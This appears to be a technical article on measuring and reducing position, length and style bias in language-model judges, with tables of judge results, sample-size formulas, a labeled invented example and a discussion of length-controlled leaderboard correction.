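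Soumik's own MT-Bench counts suggest a small position bias on ordinary answers. In the fixed order, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first answer 40 more times than the second. After the swap, the difference was 14, close to the 13 in the human labels. The difference shrank for the other four judges too, though by as few as seven verdicts for Llama.

Even a judge with no position bias on average can reverse many verdicts when the answers are swapped. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, a judge picks the same answer in both orders for 80 pairs, the first position both times for 10, and the second position both times for the other 10. The two preferences cancel, so the average bias is zero, but 20 verdicts depend on the order. Soumik calls this dependence position sensitivity. The extra ties in the table suggest that it affected at least 8% of MT-Bench pairs for each judge and about 18% for GPT-4o.

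*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, tested twelve judges. Their average position score was a modest +0.14, but they kept their verdicts after the swap in only 64.8% of comparisons. They chose the first position both times in 15.0% and the second both times in 4.2%. Most of the remaining changes presumably involved a tie in one order and a winner in the other.

Some judges also still have a strong average bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 comparisons of news summaries. It chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such comparisons, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first. Developers therefore can't assume that newer judges are free of position bias.

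A verdict can reverse by chance as well as because of position. If a judge picks between two answers at random each time, its two verdicts will disagree half the time. To separate chance from position, a developer can repeat some pairs in the same order, as Lukassen and colleagues did in their tests of padding, and compare how often the verdicts disagree with how often they disagree when the order is swapped.

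The measured flip rate also depends on how a program reads the verdict. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compared two methods on 924 pairs where the judge did not begin its reply with a verdict. Swapping the order flipped 89.7% of verdicts when a program took them from the probabilities of the first token, and 47.5% when the judge wrote out its reply first. In most of the conditions tested, the choice of method changed the judge's accuracy by less than one point, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not notice the problem.

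### When a swap is still necessary

If the styled answer always appears in the same position, measuring style bias requires judging each pair in both orders, so Soumik added mirrored copies of the markdown pairs. Answer order can also distort length scores. In Soumik's expansion pairs, the longer answer came first in 34 of 50 cases, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get a length bias score of +0.36 even if it ignored length. The real judges' length scores are probably not far off, since swapping the order changed them by no more than 0.16, but putting the longer answer first in exactly half the pairs would have avoided this uncertainty.

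Swapping the order is also necessary when the effect of position depends on the style of the answers. Zhao and colleagues saw this with citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash judged every pair of identical plain answers a tie, in 1,200 and 400 comparisons respectively. But when only one answer had citations, how often it won depended on the order. GPT-5.5 was less sensitive to order, which changed that win rate by 2.7 percentage points.

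Zhao and colleagues conclude that position bias emerges in these judges only once citations appear. Their control doesn't fully support this because it used identical plain answers, and a judge can call identical texts a tie but still favor a position when the texts differ. Two plain answers with the same content but different wording would have made a better control. Whatever the cause, a developer can't measure the position effect on one kind of pair and subtract it from the results on another, so the judge has to see the pairs of interest in both orders.

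Disagreement between the orders can also show which pairs need a human grader. Wang and colleagues picked the 20% of pairs whose verdicts varied most across orders and repeated calls, and used human labels for those. GPT-4's agreement with the annotators' majority labels rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, slightly above the individual annotators' average of 71.7%. Much of this gain was automatic, because the human labels came from the same annotators. Using human labels for a random 20% would have raised agreement to about 70%, so choosing the unstable pairs added roughly four points, or three questions out of 80. This check would miss a padded answer that wins in both orders, because the judge's verdict on it looks stable.

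## Combining the fixes and testing them on a particular judge

Reasoning before the verdict and judging in both orders can each raise agreement with people without reducing length bias, so a developer might hope to do better by combining remedies. Soumik tested one combination on the same five judges. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on the five-criterion rubric. Each judge saw the answers in both orders, and if its two verdicts disagreed, the result was a tie.

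Each table cell gives the baseline figure, then the figure for the combination. The combined agreement figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were calculated from Soumik's kappa values and verdict counts.

| Judge | Agreement with humans on MT-Bench | Ties in 400 MT-Bench pairs | Length bias (50 expansion pairs) | Accuracy on 25 truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 98 → 50 | −0.12 → +0.14 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
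| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% → 71.0% | 17 → 65 | +0.24 → +0.36 | 1.00 → 0.96 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% → 69.5% | 14 → 80 | +0.44 → +0.56 | 0.88 → 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% → 65.8% | 14 → 83 | −0.04 → +0.28 | 0.96 → 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% → 65.5% | 12 → 62 | +0.40 → +0.32 | 1.00 → 0.88 |

Agreement rose by 11.5 points for Claude, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama. The gains for Claude and Gemini remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons, but Llama's does not. GPT-4o's agreement hardly changed, because the combination matched 42 labels that the baseline had missed but missed 39 that the baseline had matched.

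The fixes do not seem to strengthen each other. When Soumik tested reasoning, the rubric and the order swap separately, their gains added up to about 10 points for Claude, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 for Llama, which is close to the gain from combining them.

Length bias moved toward the longer answer for four of the five judges. Claude's style bias also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. On LLMBar, where the worse answer often looks better, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 53.5%, a loss of 26 pairs out of 200. That drop is about 2.7 standard errors if we treat the runs as independent, so it is probably real. Some of the lost pairs must be ties, but Soumik does not report how many.

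An earlier version of Soumik's paper gives a rough idea of how well these results repeat. Claude's gain was almost the same, at 11.2 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only 1.2 points instead of 7.5. The earlier version describes a rubric with scores from 1 to 10 and a verdict based on the total, so the prompt may have changed between the runs. It also reports that the combination cut the average style bias of four judges from 0.84 to 0.58. The markdown answer always came first in the pairs used to measure this bias, so the order swap could have caused part of the drop by removing a preference for the first position.

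### How agreement and bias can rise together

A prompt can help a judge detect factual errors and still increase the credit it gives for length. On 400 ordinary pairs, for example, such a prompt might correct 30 verdicts and turn 10 correct verdicts on close pairs into wrong ones. Agreement would then rise by 20 pairs even though the bias on expansion pairs grew.

A judge's agreement with human labels can also rise because the labels favor long answers. A judge that moves toward longer answers will match more of these labels without judging quality better. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken-dialogue systems, measured a length bias of 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in language-model judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges favored longer answers by an average of 4.7 points more than people did. When people called a pair a tie and the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7%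 of the time.

Changes in how often the judges declared ties could also explain the gains in agreement. With the combination, Gemini 2.5 Flash declared 48 more ties and agreed with humans on 30 more pairs, so its whole gain could have come from matching human ties. Claude's ties fell from 98 to 50, so its gain more likely came from picking winners on pairs it had previously called ties.

These effects can't be separated using the published totals, but Soumik also released the individual verdicts. A developer could use them to isolate the effect of ties by counting matches separately on the 303 pairs with a human winner and the 97 human ties. If Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only on the ties, it did not get better at picking the better answer.

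The effect of human length preference is harder to isolate. One approach is to sort the judge's disagreements with people by whether it chose the longer answer, as *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) did for questions that need a long explanation. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice 419 times, and in 248 of those cases (59%) it chose the longer answer when people preferred the shorter one. This share depends on how often people preferred the longer answer. If they did so in 60% of pairs, a judge that made mistakes at random would pick the longer answer in 40% of its errors.

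Even with that correction, the labels do not show whether a longer answer deserved to win. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had this problem with human judges. The longer answer was also the better one in 99.3% of its original pairs. The researchers therefore generated long versions of the weaker answers and had 12 of the original annotators compare them with the best answers. They concluded that they still could not separate length bias from quality, because lengthening an answer may also change its quality.

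Accuracy on pairs with a known better answer is the best evidence that a prompt corrects real errors. The earlier version of Soumik's paper reported that the combination raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 73.5% to 80.0%, so Claude probably got better at rejecting attractive but worse answers. Reasoning alone raised it more, to 86.5%. Llama's lower LLMBar score provides no evidence that its gain on MT-Bench came from correcting real errors.

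### How many pairs a test needs

Many of the reported changes in length bias may be noise. If t is the share of ties, b the signed bias score and n the number of pairs, the 95% interval is approximately b ± h, where

h = 1.96 √((1 − t − b²)/n)

With 50 pairs, no ties and a score near zero, h is 0.28. Solving for n gives the number of pairs needed for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² (1 − t − b²)/h²

A margin of ±0.10 requires about 385 pairs if the judge never ties and b is near zero. If it ties on 40% of pairs, 231 are enough. Halving the margin to ±0.05 takes four times as many pairs, or 1,537 without ties.

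The difference between a judge's scores under two prompts is less certain than either score. If we treat two runs of 50 pairs as independent and assume no ties, the margin of error for the difference is about ±0.39. All five changes in the table fall within that margin, including GPT-4o's rise of 0.32. The direction of the changes is not strong evidence either, since four or more of the five judges would move toward longer answers 19% of the time even if the prompt had no effect.

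But Soumik gave both prompts the same pairs, which can make the comparison much more precise. Each verdict scores +1 if it favors the longer answer, 0 if it is a tie and −1 if it favors the shorter answer. The change on each pair is the new score minus the baseline score, and the standard error of the average change is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. Claude's average change of 0.26 is a total of 13 points over 50 pairs. If 13 verdicts each moved one point toward the longer answer and the rest stayed the same, the margin would be only ±0.12, and the change would be clearly real. If many verdicts moved in both directions, the margin could be close to ±0.39. The individual verdicts are therefore worth keeping even when a report gives only totals.

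### Building a test for one's own judge

Soumik's results differ so much between judges that a developer can't safely assume a combination that works on one judge will work on another. A test should use questions like those the judge will be given in practice, and include both pairs of equally good answers and pairs in which one answer is better.

| Type of pair | How to build it | What a good judge does |
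|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Pad an answer by restating its content | Ties, or slightly prefers the shorter answer |
| Restyled | Present the same content in markdown and in plain text | Ties, unless readers prefer one version |
| Truncation | Cut a complete answer at a sentence boundary | Picks the complete answer |
| Missing step | Remove one necessary step and pad the answer back to its original length | Picks the answer with the step |
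| Longer but wrong | Add a factual error to the padded version | Picks the shorter answer |

The last two types prevent a judge from scoring well just by favoring one length. Pairs in which the longer answer is better also matter. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work on reward models in which two length corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

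A program should count the words in every pair, since 16 of Soumik's 50 expansions were shorter than the original. A person should then check in a sample that the padding adds no facts and the restyling removes none.

It also helps to score an imaginary judge that always picks the longer answer. On pairs with a known winner, it should get about half right. In *JudgeSense* (2026), it scored 0.482 and 0.508 on two sets. However, balancing the pairs by length in an earlier version had accidentally made one group harder. Annotators were unanimous on only 16% of that group's pairs, compared with 54% of the other's, so a judge that was good at close calls would have looked length-biased.

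The developer then runs every prompt on every pair in both orders, with the same model version and settings. Four prompts are enough to test every combination of reasoning, a rubric and an order swap: a plain prompt, one with reasoning, one with a rubric and one with both. Running each prompt in both orders gives results with and without the swap, making eight combinations. Soumik tested only five of them, so the effect of leaving one remedy out of the full set is unknown. Yin and colleagues tested a bias warning and a second-pass review separately and left combining them to future work.

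Some pairs should also go through the same prompt twice in the same order, to measure how often verdicts change by chance. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that this rate differs about 40-fold between judges.

The two orders of a pair are not independent observations, so 385 pairs judged twice still count as 385 observations. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a bootstrap, drawing 2,000 random samples of whole pairs with replacement to measure how much the result varies. For shares near 0% or 100%, they use the Wilson interval, because the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero when a judge makes no mistakes. With the Wilson interval, a judge that gets all 25 truncation pairs right could still have a true accuracy as low as 87%.

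If the developer tries many prompts and keeps the best one, its score will be partly due to luck. The final figures should therefore come from pairs that were not used to choose the prompt.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer compares three prompts. The plain prompt asks which answer is better. The strict prompt tells the judge to ignore length and style and to declare a tie if both answers reach the same conclusion. The targeted prompt asks the judge to list any fact or step that appears in only one answer, and then decide.

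The test uses 400 expansion pairs, 400 restyled pairs, 200 pairs with a real difference in quality, and 400 ordinary pairs with human labels, of which 100 are ties. The judge compares every pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts disagree, the result counts as a tie. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Measure | Plain | Strict | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion pairs: longer / shorter / tie | 180 / 60 / 160 | 40 / 24 / 336 | 112 / 64 / 224 |
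| Length bias | +0.30 | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| Style bias | +0.35 | +0.03 | +0.10 |
| Real differences: better / worse / tie | 164 / 16 / 20 | 110 / 4 / 86 | 168 / 12 / 20 |
| Resolution | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Human winners matched (of 300) | 235 | 195 | 240 |
| Human ties matched (of 100) | 15 | 67 | 24 |
| Agreement with humans | 62.5% | 65.5% | 66.0% |
| Cost per 1,000 pairs | $4.00 | $4.10 | $6.50 |

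With the strict prompt, the judge picks the better answer in 54 fewer of the 200 pairs with a real difference than it does with the plain prompt. Even if a program broke the ties at random, the strict prompt would yield the better answer only 76.5% of the time, compared with 87% for the plain prompt. A developer who looked only at bias and agreement would still prefer the strict prompt, because it nearly removes both biases and raises agreement by three points for almost the same cost. Agreement rises because the judge matches 52 more human ties and only 40 fewer human winners.

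The targeted prompt leaves more bias but keeps the judge's ability to tell answers apart. Its length bias is 0.12 ± 0.06, so some preference for longer answers almost certainly remains. Its resolution is 0.04 higher than the plain prompt's, with a margin of about ±0.11 if we treat the runs as independent. The true resolution could therefore be up to 0.07 lower than the plain prompt's, and a developer who can't accept that loss needs to test more than 200 pairs with a real difference.

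Given these trade-offs, the targeted prompt is better for choosing the best of several answers. The strict prompt might still suit someone who only wants to check whether two systems reach the same conclusions.

### Correcting for length after the verdicts

A developer can also leave the judge's prompt alone and correct the results statistically. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a leaderboard on which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They estimate what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. Their regression has the form

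P(model wins) = logistic(M + L + D)

Here M is the difference in overall strength between the two models, L is the effect of the difference in length, and D is how their relative strength depends on the difficulty of the instruction. The logistic function turns the sum into a probability. L levels off for large differences in length, so a thousand extra words count for little more than five hundred. After the regression is fitted, L is set to zero and the predicted probabilities are averaged over all the instructions.

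In an invented example where M is 0.2, L is 0.6 and D is zero, the model wins 69% of the time, or 55% without L.

The correction made the leaderboard much harder to manipulate through length. When Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its corrected rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's, which comes from human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

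It also opened another way to cheat, because a developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters so that the regression attributed their losses to length. With this trick, a set of GPT-4 outputs with a raw win rate of 3.7% got a corrected win rate of 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length effect brought the corrected rate down to 12.2%.

AlpacaEval's official leaderboard still ranks models by length-controlled win rate, as *Pinned and Still Unstable* noted in September 2026. Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark, has a similar correction built in. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports that this correction lowered one model's score on hard prompts from 20.40 to 17.30 with the same answers and verdicts.

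The method corrects an average without changing individual verdicts, so it is useful for ranking models but not for labeling training pairs or choosing between two answers. It also needs about 400 items per comparison, according to *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), which reports raw win rates for smaller sets.

A single correction for all questions can also miss bias among answers to the same question. *One Bias After Another* tested this with reward models that choose the best of 64 answers to a prompt. After a general length correction, the average correlation between score and length within prompts was 0.116, compared with 0.035 for the paper's own method. If a model's longer answers win because they contain more useful information, the regression may also attribute some of that deserved advantage to length.

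### Removing formatting before judging

The same regression can include formatting, such as the number of lists in each answer. Soumik recommends more directly putting both answers in the same format before judging. A simple program can remove heading marks, bullets and bold type at almost no cost, whereas having the judge rewrite both answers in a separate call makes judging several times more expensive.

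Soumik did not test this step. It should work best when the answers differ only in their markup, because removing it makes them identical. But a bulleted answer often consists of short fragments, which look different from full paragraphs even without the bullets, so the judge might still prefer one. Removing markup also doesn't address length bias.

The program can also destroy useful content. Python code depends on indentation, a table may become unreadable as plain text, and a numbered list may be what the user asked for. A developer can avoid much of this by leaving code and tables intact and checking requested formats on the original answers. To measure the remaining style bias, the developer can run the restyled pairs through the program before judging them. Adding pairs in which the user requested a format would show what information the judge loses.
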